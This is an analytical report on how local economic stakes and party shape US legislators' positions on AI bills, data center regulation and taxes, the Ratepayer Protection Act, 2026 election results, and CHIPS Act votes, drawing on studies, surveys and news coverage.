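*How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025), the first in a series of Brookings Institution articles covering 2025, counted 260 AI bills by late June. Democrats had introduced 173 and Republicans 84, and only three had sponsors from both parties. Democrats held about 45% of state legislative seats in late 2021. If their share was similar in 2025, they introduced roughly two and a half times as many AI bills per legislator as Republicans did. This gap is much wider than the party gap in votes, probably because legislators choose which bills to write but have to vote on whatever reaches the floor.

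Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, looked for the kinds of state where these bills appear. They used *qualitative comparative analysis*, a method designed for small numbers of cases. The researcher rates every state as high or low on several traits, such as income or the governor's party, and on the outcome, such as the number of AI bills. A computer then searches for combinations of traits shared by states with a high outcome. The result is a list of combinations, and very different ones can lead to the same outcome. A regression instead estimates how much each trait matters on average, with the other traits held constant.

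Each recipe has a *coverage* score, which measures how much of the outcome it accounts for. The recipe with high coverage for proposing many AI bills combined a Democratic-leaning electorate with a young population, as in Nevada and Virginia. The other recipe combined high income with a Democratic governor, as in Massachusetts and Connecticut. New York, California, Illinois and three other states fit both recipes.

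*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, by the same researchers (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), examines what happens to the bills. It covers 386 bills up to October 20, 2025, and adds two traits. *Human capital* is an index that combines education, patents and high-tech employment, and the state's *business profile* is an index of available capital, business connections and entrepreneurship. The table lists the recipes from both articles.

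| Outcome | Kinds of state |
|---|---|
| Many bills proposed | Democratic-leaning and young; high-income with a Democratic governor |
| Few bills proposed | Republican-leaning; older and poorer; older with a Republican governor |
| Bills tend not to pass | Weak business profile; low human capital; high-income and Democratic-leaning; Republican-leaning with a Democratic governor |
| Bills tend not to fail | Democratic governor; low human capital; Republican-leaning with little poverty |
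| Bills remain pending | Strong business profile with Democratic voters and governor; Democratic-leaning with high human capital and much poverty |

Passage rates also varied by type of bill. States passed 44 of the 114 bills on the government's own use and oversight of AI, or 39%. They passed 15.5% of bills on transparency, such as labels on AI-generated content, and an even smaller share of bills to protect individuals. Denford and colleagues attribute the gap to broad agreement about good government and to disputes over what is fair, for example between health insurers and patients. The gap also fits Stigler's account, because rules for state agencies impose few costs on companies that could organize against them.

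### Does business stall AI bills or help them along?

The Brookings results on business seem to conflict. Rich, Democratic-leaning states tend not to pass the AI bills their legislators propose, and Denford and colleagues speculate that powerful technology companies there persuade legislators to slow the bills down. But they also report that fewer AI bills fail in states with strong business conditions, and they credit companies with supplying expertise and helping to improve the drafts. A weak business profile was the combination of conditions most strongly associated with bills not passing.

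Part of the conflict comes from the definitions. A bill that has not failed may have passed or may still be pending, and bills in Democratic states with strong business conditions tended to remain pending. A bill that companies kept in committee for a year would count as "not failed", just like one they helped write and pass. A low failure rate therefore cannot show whether companies were helping or obstructing.

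The business index is also a poor measure of the AI industry's local stake, because a state could score high by having many banks and new restaurants. The human capital index is closer because it includes the share of jobs in high-tech industries, but it combines that share with university degrees and patents. Denford and colleagues explain the results for this index by the supply of experts who can advise a legislature. That may be right, but it isn't a finding about what employers wanted. Neither of their explanations for the role of business draws on lobbying records or interviews.

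The data also have problems. Six traits rated high or low give 64 possible combinations, more than there are states, so many combinations have no state and others have only one. The January article places Virginia in one group defined by having a Republican governor and in another defined by having a Democratic one. It also gives two different date ranges for its bills, the 2025 session and January 2023 onward.

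The status of the bills is uncertain too. Dawson and colleagues wrote that most of the 53 bills against nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material had died in committee by the summer. But in the October data, at least 80% of the bills in both the individual-protection and transparency groups were still pending. These accounts are hard to reconcile. The series also tracks far fewer bills than MultiState, which counted 1,208 for 2025, so the recipes may depend on which bills Brookings chose to follow. The recipes are best read as descriptions of where AI bills appear. The party pattern is the most believable part because it matches the count of sponsors.

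### When an industry wants AI regulated

Histories of individual bills give more direct evidence of what companies want. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied four AI measures that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022. They read the testimony and followed each bill through its committee and floor votes.

Idaho's 2019 law concerned software that estimates whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. Such software threatens bail insurance companies, which lose business when judges release people without bail. The head of the companies' trade group, the American Bail Coalition, helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias, but some Republicans disputed that bias was a real problem. The Republican sponsor settled for requiring transparency, and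 the Republican-dominated legislature unanimously passed a bill that opened the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

Colorado's 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against it or asked for large changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favor. A year later, Colorado restricted facial recognition in schools and policing with some Republican support. Only two witnesses opposed that bill, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a young company that sells the technology. The police, who would have used it, were divided.

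In these cases, Republicans voted against rules that an established industry opposed and for rules that another established industry wanted. This fits the idea that legislators respond to organized companies, including companies that AI threatens.

The cases do not show that *local* stakes mattered, however. Bail companies and insurance agents work in most parts of a state, so their influence would probably reach legislators everywhere rather than vary by district. The sample also included only enacted laws, so it could not include a bill that a dominant local employer killed in committee, which would be the clearest sign of a local stake.

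### What officials say about AI and jobs

Jacobson and colleagues combined these histories with a December 2021 survey of all 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices answered, about 2%, and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. Legislators who care about AI were probably more likely to reply, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Large differences between the parties are more informative. When asked whom to listen to on AI policy, Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats gave more weight to academics and the federal government.

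If Republicans listen more to companies, a large local employer may influence their AI votes more than Democrats'. On trade with China, however, Democrats were the ones who clearly responded to local imports, probably because unions kept them informed. Legislators in both parties might respond to local economic stakes but hear about them from different organizations.

The legislators also said whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits in particular uses. For automating labor, 30% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans said they do. Nobody has compared these answers with the jobs in the legislators' districts.

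In a larger survey, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) questioned 524 county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Local economies hardly changed in the year between the two waves, so national news about AI is a much more plausible cause of the shift.

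Among the officials, 48% expected AI to reduce employment in their community by 2050, while 17% expected it to increase employment. Retraining programs had the support of 76%. Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed about what AI would do, but Democrats were consistently more favorable to regulation, wage subsidies and a stronger safety net. Officials who expect the same local job losses may therefore support different laws.

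Hatz and colleagues compared answers by party, gender and education. Comparing them by local industry too would test whether officials in places with many exposed workers are more worried. It would also show whether officials know their area's economic stake in AI, which is doubtful because 52% said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI.

### An experiment on legislators' attention

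Surveys record opinions, but Schiff and Schiff measured behavior in a field experiment they ran with an AI think tank in late 2021. They emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices and randomly varied the message. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received facts and a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers also varied the subject, with some messages about economic and technological competition and others about ethics. They recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

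The published article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that facts raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34% compared with the control group, a difference too small to matter. These are relative increases, so an office that was unlikely to click remained unlikely to. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), a summary for a London School of Economics blog, gives 30% for stories. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, and so did legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law.

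Economic messages did no better than ethical ones in either party. This is weak evidence against the influence of local jobs on legislators, because the economic messages were about matters such as competition between the United States and China, which few legislators would connect with a particular employer in their district. The study also measured clicks and webinar registrations, and a legislator can read about an issue without changing a vote.

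The same design could directly test how knowing the local stakes affects whether legislators sponsor AI bills. Researchers could send some offices an estimate of how many people in their district work in jobs that AI may change, send others the national figure, and record which legislators sponsor AI bills in the next session. Because researchers would assign the messages at random, neither party nor other district characteristics could explain a difference in sponsorship.

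## Do data centers make legislators more or less favorable to regulation?

Data centers do not consistently make legislators more or less favorable to regulation. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, two legislators who represented Prince William County in 2026 disagreed over the industry's biggest tax break in the state. The delegate defended it, while the senator had spent four years trying to end it. Elsewhere, legislators have become more willing to limit data centers, both in states with many of them and in states with few. Virginia's votes on rules for AI systems themselves show no sign that data centers mattered.

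### What a data center brings and costs

Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft together expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026, PBS News reported. Few of the resulting jobs last beyond construction. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which evaluates state programs for the legislature, estimated in 2024 that about 1,500 people work on a data center site at the height of construction, while a typical finished building of 250,000 square feet employs about 50.

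Data centers benefit their host county mainly through tax revenue. Virginia counties tax the computers as well as the buildings, and the computers are expensive. The commission found that data centers supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in five places where the industry was well established. At the top of that range, losing the industry would mean much higher taxes for homeowners or deep cuts to schools.

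Virginia has exempted data center equipment from its sales tax since 2010 to attract the companies, and the exemption runs to 2035. State finance staff expect it to cost $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027 and up to $1.79 billion by 2032 (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk*). All Virginians bear that loss, while the property tax from data centers stays in the counties that host them.

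Electricity costs spread over an even wider area. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said in her *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026) that electric bills had risen by more than 18% on average in a year and a half. Data centers are only one possible cause, and the study that used interstate highways as an instrument found no sign that data centers had raised household prices. They may still raise future bills. The Virginia commission expected growing demand to add between $14 and $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill from the state's largest utility by 2040. Virginia also shares a regional grid with Ohio, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and several other states, so households in those states may have to pay for power lines and plants that Virginia's data centers need.

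Data centers also cause problems for their neighbors. Developers need large tracts of land and have been looking for them deeper in rural areas. PBS News describes ranchers and farmers allying with environmental groups over concerns about drought-stricken waterways, pollution and the loss of farmland. Nearby residents also hear the cooling equipment, which can run day and night.

County lines therefore matter a good deal. Two legislators from opposite ends of a county both represent people who benefit from its data center revenue, but only one of them may have constituents living next to the buildings.

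### From tax breaks to limits

State legislators used to compete for data centers. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, compares two sets of state bills he reviewed for the technology policy website Tech Policy Press. In his 2025 review, which covered the previous few years, about 98 of 308 bills (32%) introduced or increased incentives for data centers. In his 2026 set, about 54 of 473 bills (11%) did, and some of those incentives were meant to reduce harm, such as help for data centers that bring their own nuclear power or capture their waste heat. Almost 90% of the 2026 bills tried to address or investigate problems that data centers cause.

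The newer bills also addressed concerns that had been rare in earlier ones. Some limit the confidentiality agreements that developers ask local officials to sign. Others require companies to set aside money to restore sites they might abandon, or give local governments more zoning power over data centers.

By the end of July 2026, 47 of the measures had become law or passed as resolutions. Sixteen imposed new rules on data centers, nine cut existing incentives and twelve called for studies or data collection. Only two increased incentives, both enacted in April 2025. Bernard tracks these bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group. Sorting them takes judgment, but no plausible difference in sorting would change 32% to 11%.

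Local stakes could explain part of the change. As companies proposed sites in more places, more legislators had to answer to constituents about a project in their own district. Still, opinion seems to have changed faster than local economies did. In November 2025 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, celebrated in a press release Google's plan to invest $40 billion in data centers there. In late August 2026, two months before an election, he ordered an "immediate" pause on approving new data centers, although Google's investment was presumably worth as much to Texas as before.

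### Virginia's fight over the tax exemption

Virginia is the best place to look for an effect of hosting data centers that is separate from party, because Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in 2026 and still disagreed. The dispute nearly shut down the state government, and the House speaker, Don Scott, called it "a civil war among Democrats".

The dispute began on February 22, when the Senate's finance committee released a budget that ended the sales tax exemption. Danica Roem, the senator from Prince William who had proposed repeal year after year, had offered a budget amendment to end it, which she estimated would save $1 billion. "At least I gave (Sen. Lucas) the best bargaining chip I could," she said, according to SWVA Today's *General Assembly adjourns without budget, will return April 23*. Louise Lucas, who chairs the committee, represents Portsmouth, about 150 miles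 from the main cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. Her constituents share the cost of the exemption but get none of northern Virginia's property tax revenue.

In the House, Luke Torian of Prince William chaired the Appropriations Committee. His budget kept the exemption but required data centers to cut pollution and use more clean energy. "We put some guardrails on data centers but didn't take the money," he told Government Technology. At the March deadline for a budget agreement, he told the House there would be none because the Senate insisted on repeal, which he said the House should not accept, Virginia Business reported. He also praised the industry's role in Virginia's economy and the state's reputation for supporting business, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Torian opposed repeal even though it would have given his committee more than $1 billion a year to spend.

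In June the two chambers agreed to keep the exemption but tax the electricity that data centers use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would owe about $9.6 million. The state will return anything it collects above $600 million a year, which the industry would reach at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, so the tax can bring back at most a little under half of what the exemption costs.

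The final roll calls are weak evidence of legislators' positions on data centers, because each was a vote on the entire $207 billion budget, including teachers' pay and cannabis sales. The Senate passed it 23–16 with the votes of all its Democrats, and the House passed it 71–22. The legislators' positions are clearer from the amendments they offered and the deals they refused. Roem promised to propose repeal again the next year.

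Geography is one possible explanation for the split within Prince William. Roem represents the western part of the county, around Manassas and Gainesville, where most of the county's existing and proposed data centers are. Torian represents the eastern part, near the Potomac. Both legislators' constituents benefit from the county's revenue, but Roem's are more likely to live near the buildings and power lines. Josh Thomas, a Democratic delegate from the Gainesville area, fits this pattern. In 2025 he sponsored a bill to require developers of large data centers to study a site's noise effects on nearby homes and schools before local officials approved it. The legislature passed the bill, but the Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed it.

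These are only three legislators, and their positions have other possible explanations. Torian led negotiations for a chamber that wanted to study repeal before voting on it, and the new governor, Abigail Spanberger, shared that view. Roem had campaigned against subsidies to large companies for years and may have held the same opinion in any district.

Local opposition to data centers can change who represents a place, as it did in Loudoun County, Virginia's other center of the industry. In November 2025, voters in a state House district covering the rural west of Loudoun and part of neighboring Fauquier County replaced Republican Geary Higgins with Democrat John McAuliff, who campaigned heavily on data centers. Loudoun gets more tax revenue from data centers than any other county in the state, but that revenue goes to the whole county, and residents of the rural west worried about losing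 farmland and open country to new sites.

### Georgia and states with fewer data centers

Georgia's data centers grew quickly in the 2020s, mostly around Atlanta. Republicans in the state were the first to try to withdraw the industry's sales tax exemption. The legislature, which they controlled, voted in 2024 to suspend it for two years, but Governor Brian Kemp, also a Republican, vetoed the bill. In both Georgia and Virginia, a legislative chamber controlled by the governor's own party turned against the exemption. The conflict between what the state gives up and what a few counties gain exists whichever party is in charge.

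Voters in Georgia had a more direct way to respond, because they elect the commissioners who set the rates of the state's largest electric utility. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Voter Anger At High Electric Bills And Data Centers* reports that Democrats ousted two Republican incumbents from the commission in November 2025. Arnold's traceability condition is easier to meet here than in a legislature, since commissioners approve the rates that appear on the bill. The result doesn't show how much of the anger was about data centers rather than high bills in general.

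Oklahoma has far fewer data centers than Virginia or Georgia, and its legislators hardly disagreed over a ratepayer bill written by Brad Boles, a Republican from Marlow. The House first passed it 92–2 (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *House Advances Rep. Boles' Bill to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026), and final passage in May was unanimous (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *OK Legislature Advances Data Center Ratepayer Protection Bill to Governor*, 2026). Protecting households from higher utility bills appeals both to legislators who want more data centers and to those who want none, so such a lopsided vote can't show which kind of district each legislator came from.

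The strictest statewide measures came from legislatures in states with smaller data center industries. Maine has hardly any large data centers, and its legislature passed a moratorium, which the governor vetoed. New York's legislature also passed one. Virginia's legislature, where the industry is much larger, debated taxes instead. We would expect this if property tax revenue makes legislators reluctant to stop construction. But Democrats control both the Maine and New York legislatures, and two states are too few to tell whether the smaller industry or the party in power made the difference.

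### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The main congressional vote on data centers came on September 16, 2026, when the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417–3. The bill would require each state's utility regulators to consider rules that make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they cause. Regulators would have to begin within a year and finish within two, but they could decide not to change anything. The bill would write into law parts of President Trump's "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", a voluntary agreement that more than 300 utilities, technology companies and others had signed.

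Before the vote, the bill's sponsors had removed the most organized objection, which came from the steel industry. The original text covered any customer with a very high peak demand for electricity, which would have included steel mills. The House Energy and Commerce Committee narrowed it to facilities that mainly store data or run computations, and the American Iron and Steel Institute and similar groups dropped their objections, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The committee approved the bill 52–0 on July 21 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026). The roll call therefore doesn't show the steel industry's influence, which changed the bill's definitions.

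The three members who voted no, Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, were all Democrats from the left of their party and probably wanted a stronger bill. Several other Democrats called the bill too weak but let it pass. The committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, called it a good start that didn't go far enough, and Paul Tonko of New York told colleagues, "We are not doing what this moment demands of us," according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. A study that coded every no vote as support for the data center industry would misclassify Lee, Tlaib and Ramirez.

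Members from host counties voted like everyone else, probably because the bill required no state to do anything, so nobody's district stood to lose.

The bill had 35 Republican and seven Democratic cosponsors. Roll Call noted that many of the Republicans were in competitive races, among them Jen Kiggans of Virginia, Tom Barrett of Michigan and Ryan Mackenzie of Pennsylvania. The lead sponsors, Castor and the Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, were two of their parties' most vulnerable members. In the trade votes, fear of the next election also made members respond more strongly to local stakes. On this bill, that fear may have influenced members regardless of local stakes, since those in close races had reason to sign whether or not a data center was nearby. Nobody has yet compared the cosponsors' districts with those of other vulnerable members.

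In the Senate, party mattered more. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reported that on September 30 the bill got 57 of the 60 votes it needed to come up for debate. Four Democrats voted yes: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and both senators from Georgia, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. The other 53 yes votes match the number of Republicans in the chamber. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted a law requiring data centers to cover their costs. John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of denying his party a win before the election.

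Georgia's senators may have thought that voters angry about electricity rates would punish a no vote, but the same reasoning should have moved Virginia's senators, who both voted no even though their state has more data centers. The nearness of an election doesn't explain the difference either. Ossoff and Virginia's Mark Warner were both up for reelection that November and took opposite sides, while Warnock, who wasn't, voted with Ossoff.

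### Who sponsors stricter bills

Members of Congress have proposed several tougher measures, and the lead sponsors mostly come from states with modest numbers of data centers.

| Measure | What it would do | Where the lead sponsors come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Make state regulators consider charging data centers for grid upgrades | Colorado and Florida; Ohio for the Senate version |
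| Martin Heinrich's bill | Require data centers and other large users to finance the grid infrastructure they need | New Mexico |
| GRID Act | Keep the cost of powering data centers away from other customers | Missouri |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Halt data centers nationally until Congress passes AI safety laws and labor protections | Vermont and New York |

The Electric Power Research Institute, the utility industry's research body, estimated that data centers used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, 5% of New Jersey's and 4% of Georgia's. Senator Bernie Sanders's state, Vermont, has hardly any data centers. Neither Missouri nor New Mexico is among the ten states with the most capacity. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who introduced the moratorium bill in the House, represents parts of the Bronx and Queens, where land is too scarce and expensive for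 the largest data centers.

The strictest national bills come from members with little local revenue at risk, much as the strictest state bills came from Maine and New York. But with so few sponsors, the members' own convictions explain the pattern at least as well. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would lift their data center moratorium only once Congress had regulated AI and protected workers, so they are using data centers as leverage over the AI industry. Their opinions about AI probably led to their position on data centers.

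In February, Davidson and Portuondo (2026), in *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress*, described congressional Republicans as far from settled on a strategy of their own. Bernard found them less willing than Republicans in state legislatures to address the harms of data centers, perhaps because of their closer ties to the White House. The exception was protecting ratepayers, which Trump's pledge made politically safer. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who sponsors the GRID Act, broke with his party's general caution. A state legislator and a member of Congress from the same town have the same data centers nearby, so the local economy can't explain why their positions differ.

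Data centers in one state can also raise costs for constituents in another. *House Committee Advances Data Center Energy Bill*, a summary by CREFC, an association of real estate lenders, reports that Pallone called for a halt to data center development. His state, New Jersey, has its own data centers but shares a regional grid with Virginia, so counting only those in New Jersey would understate what his constituents might pay.

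### What voters think and how they voted

Most Americans do not want a data center nearby. *House votes to curb AI data center costs* (Santaliz, 2026) cites a May 2026 Gallup survey in which about 70% of respondents opposed building one in their area. The University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 1,000 people a similar question in late August, and 65% were opposed, including 76% of Democrats, 71% of independents and 52% of Republicans. Both samples are national, so most respondents probably have no data center nearby, and neither survey shows whether living near one makes people more or less hostile.

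Trump wrote in August that communities that rejected data centers would end up "backwards and poor", and he promised lower taxes and jobs to those that accepted them. This put Republicans in competitive districts in an awkward position, because about half of Republican voters and most independents disagreed with him.

Data centers had become a campaign issue by the 2025 elections. Spanberger ran for governor of Virginia partly on the industry's demand for energy, and Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, thought the issue had also helped Democrats in New Jersey and Georgia. In Michigan's August 2026 primaries, Democrats nominated two critics of data centers, Abdul El-Sayed for the Senate and William Lawrence, a co-founder of the Sunrise Movement, for a House seat around Lansing. El-Sayed had endorsed state and local moratoriums until Congress enacted national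 protections, according to E&E News' *Data center foes win big in Tuesday's primaries*. The Republican incumbent in the Lansing seat, Tom Barrett, was a cosponsor of the Ratepayer Protection Act, so both candidates there had found it useful to promise limits of some kind. Opponents of data centers in Michigan organized sooner than anyone who stood to gain, as had happened with Ford's battery plant near Marshall.

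Voters sided with limits on data centers in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures decided on November 3, 2026, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election site Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine towns. They rejected 13 measures that favored data centers, including four that would have rezoned residential land in Wilmington, Ohio. Voters had also sided with limits in six earlier votes in 2026.

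The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require extra review for data centers and some other projects. Rep. Fedorchak's office says North Dakota already makes large electricity users pay the costs they impose on the power system. That may have made voters less worried about their electricity bills, but the vote could have had other causes.

These results measure the local stake more directly than any roll call in Congress, because many of the voters lived near a proposed site. In Janesville, Wisconsin, which lost its General Motors plant in 2008, residents voted to require a public vote on any project costing more than $450 million at the old factory site, even though they could have used the jobs and tax revenue. The places that voted are not typical, however. Ohio alone accounted for 21 of the 41 measures, and towns hold such votes where a project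 has already caused trouble, so the results leave out places that welcomed a data center.

Candidates for higher office ran on the issue too. Democrats with tough positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three states are major centers of the industry. Ohio's Republican senator, Jon Husted, who had led the effort to pass the ratepayer bill in the Senate, lost to Sherrod Brown, whose advertisements blamed Husted for giving away $2.5 billion to attract a huge data center to Wood County. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, also sees the influence of data centers in a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

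Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) uses the magazine's ratings of every member of Congress, which run from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) and are based on votes and public statements. Of the Republicans who had lost their seats by publication, 13 of 15 in the House and two of five in the Senate were boosters. The article doesn't compare these figures with the share of boosters among all Republicans in competitive seats. If most of them were boosters, most of the losers would be too, even if no voter had thought about AI. Republicans were also losing more broadly. Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats that week, and Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber by the time Bonatesta counted.

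Sponsoring the mild Ratepayer Protection Act didn't protect Evans, Kiggans and Mackenzie, vulnerable Republicans who lost along with Husted. They might have lost by more without it, or voters may have agreed with Schumer that the bill would change little. Legislators in other states will probably conclude that opposing data centers is popular, whatever caused the defeats, and that belief could influence their votes in 2027 more than the data centers in their own districts do.

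### Positions on AI itself

Bills on data centers and bills on AI systems mostly concern different things. Bernard observed that some activists oppose data centers because they dislike AI, but that this motive is almost absent from state legislators' bills. Those bills deal with power, water, noise and taxes, and would be much the same if the data centers were used for something other than AI. In Congress, by contrast, at least 13 of the 43 data center bills he counted refer to AI in their titles.

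Some evidence suggests that members of Congress treat data centers separately from other AI issues. On Newsweek's five-point scorecard, Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. If members' views on data centers simply reflected their views on AI, a similar gap should have appeared in every category.

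NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* seems to contradict this. The reporter sorted 256 members by their general attitude to AI and called the results "strikingly partisan". But remarks about infrastructure counted toward the result. Senator Mike Lee of Utah, for example, would likely be classed as positive because of an article calling for easier permits so that companies could build more AI infrastructure. Some of the partisan gap may therefore reflect differences over data centers. Both rankings also depend on journalists' judgment, and neither accounts for what members' districts contain.

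Virginia allows a more direct comparison because its legislators, including those from data center counties, also voted on a major consumer-protection AI bill. House Bill 2094, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have put duties on companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that heavily influence decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. Its main sponsor, Michelle Maldonado, is a Democrat from Manassas, a city surrounded by Prince William County that has its own data centers. The House passed the bill 51–47 and the Senate 21–19, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025), and the House accepted the Senate's version 52–46. Steptoe's *Virginia High-Risk AI Bill Vetoed* reports that Youngkin vetoed the bill in March, calling it burdensome for Virginia businesses.

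These totals almost exactly match the parties' seats, since Democrats then held 51 of 100 in the House and 21 of 40 in the Senate. If one Democratic senator had changed sides, the Senate would have tied, and the Republican lieutenant governor could have broken the tie. The Democratic senators from Loudoun and Prince William almost certainly voted yes. The bill also had to pass the Appropriations Committee, whose chair, Torian, refused a year later to give up the data center industry's tax exemption. The committee sent the bill to the floor 12–10. Prince William's Democrats disagreed over data centers, but party was enough to predict the vote on AI.

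That is one bill in one state, and it imposed no costs on data center buildings. The same legislators might split differently on an AI bill that could reduce demand for computing, because it would put the county's tax revenue at risk.

The federal ban on state AI laws is the one measure that could have affected both AI and data center regulation. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned in *AI in Energy* that the version in the 2025 budget bill might have kept states from legislating on the permitting, construction and operation of data centers. Evans voted for the House version of that budget, according to Center for American Progress Action, a Democratic-aligned advocacy group, and a year later he was leading the ratepayer bill. A member from a county that depends on data center taxes might have wanted the ban to stop a state moratorium, while a member whose constituents were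 fighting a new site had reason to oppose the ban even if he thought AI systems needed no rules. Positions on the ban are therefore a poor measure of views on AI regulation in any district where a company wants to build a data center.

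## Do chip plants predict votes on chip subsidies and export controls?

Chip plants poorly predicted which House Republicans voted for chip subsidies in 2022. Most Ohio Republicans voted yes six months after Intel chose their state for a factory. Every House Republican from Arizona, Idaho and Oregon voted no, although those states made far more chips than Ohio. Votes on export controls have been nearly unanimous, so bill sponsorship is better evidence. It suggests that local stakes mattered for one bill, which a large chip maker wanted.

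### How a budget deal changed the CHIPS Act vote

The CHIPS and Science Act set aside $39 billion to help companies build, expand and modernize chip factories in the United States, and created a 25% tax credit for their investments. It passed the Senate 64–33 on July 27, 2022, and the House 243–187 the next day, according to The Hill's *House passes chips and science bill, sending measure to Biden's desk*. Every House Democrat voted yes except Sara Jacobs of California, who voted "present" because her grandfather founded the chip designer Qualcomm. Any effect of local stakes would therefore be visible only in the Republican votes.

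Many Republicans turned against the chip bill because of a dispute over a separate Democratic package on climate, health and taxes. *Long-Awaited 'CHIPS and Science Act' Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama* (Thomas, 2022) reports that on June 30 Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, threatened to block the chip bill if Democrats went ahead with the package, which they could pass without Republican votes. Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat whose vote they needed, then said he would support only the health measures, and enough Republicans let the chip bill proceed. Hours after the Senate passed it, Manchin and Chuck Schumer announced a deal on the larger package after all, which became the Inflation Reduction Act.

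House Republican leaders opposed the chip bill but had planned to let members vote as they liked. That evening they told members to vote no. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the senior Republican on the committee that had worked on the bill's science provisions, called himself "disgusted" by the deal and voted against the bill. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that all eight Georgia Republicans also voted no, including Buddy Carter, who had championed earlier versions. Carter also wanted some provisions on competition with China that negotiators had dropped.

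The Hill's *Why two dozen in House GOP supported CHIPS despite last-minute whip* reports that Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania predicted, before Republican leaders reversed course, that at least 30 Republicans would vote yes. Only 24 did. John Katko of New York doubted that the leaders had changed many votes, but if Fitzpatrick's estimate was right, they changed at least six.

In February 2022, two weeks after Intel announced its Ohio plant, the House passed an earlier, broader bill on competition with China that contained similar chip subsidies. No Ohio Republican voted for it, and the only Republican who did was Adam Kinzinger of Illinois. Thomas attributes the lack of Republican support to partisan provisions that mostly had little to do with innovation. The plant did not win over Ohio's Republicans until Congress removed those provisions.

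### Which Republicans voted yes

The table lists the 24 Republican yes votes alongside the large chip plants that each state had, or that companies had announced there, by the day of the vote. It also includes four states whose Republicans all voted no.

| State | Republicans voting yes | Large plants running or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 8 of 12: Balderson, Carey, Chabot, Gibbs, Gonzalez, Johnson, Joyce, Turner | Intel, Licking County (announced January 2022) |
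| Indiana | 2 of 7: Baird, Hollingsworth | SkyWater, West Lafayette (announced that month) |
| New York | 2 of 7: Jacobs, Katko | GlobalFoundries near Albany; Wolfspeed near Utica |
| Texas | 2 of 24: Granger, McCaul | Samsung in Austin and Taylor; Texas Instruments in and around Dallas and in Sherman |
| California | 2 of 11: Garcia, Kim | Mostly older, smaller plants; many chip designers |
| Illinois | 2 of 5: Davis, Kinzinger | None of comparable size |
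| Michigan | 2 of 7: Meijer, Upton | None of comparable size |
| Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, West Virginia, Wyoming | 1 each: Cole, Fitzpatrick, McKinley, Cheney | None of comparable size |
| Arizona | 0 of 4 | Intel in Chandler; TSMC in Phoenix |
| Idaho | 0 of 2 | Micron in Boise |
| Oregon | 0 of 1 | Intel in Hillsboro |
| Georgia | 0 of 8 | None of comparable size |

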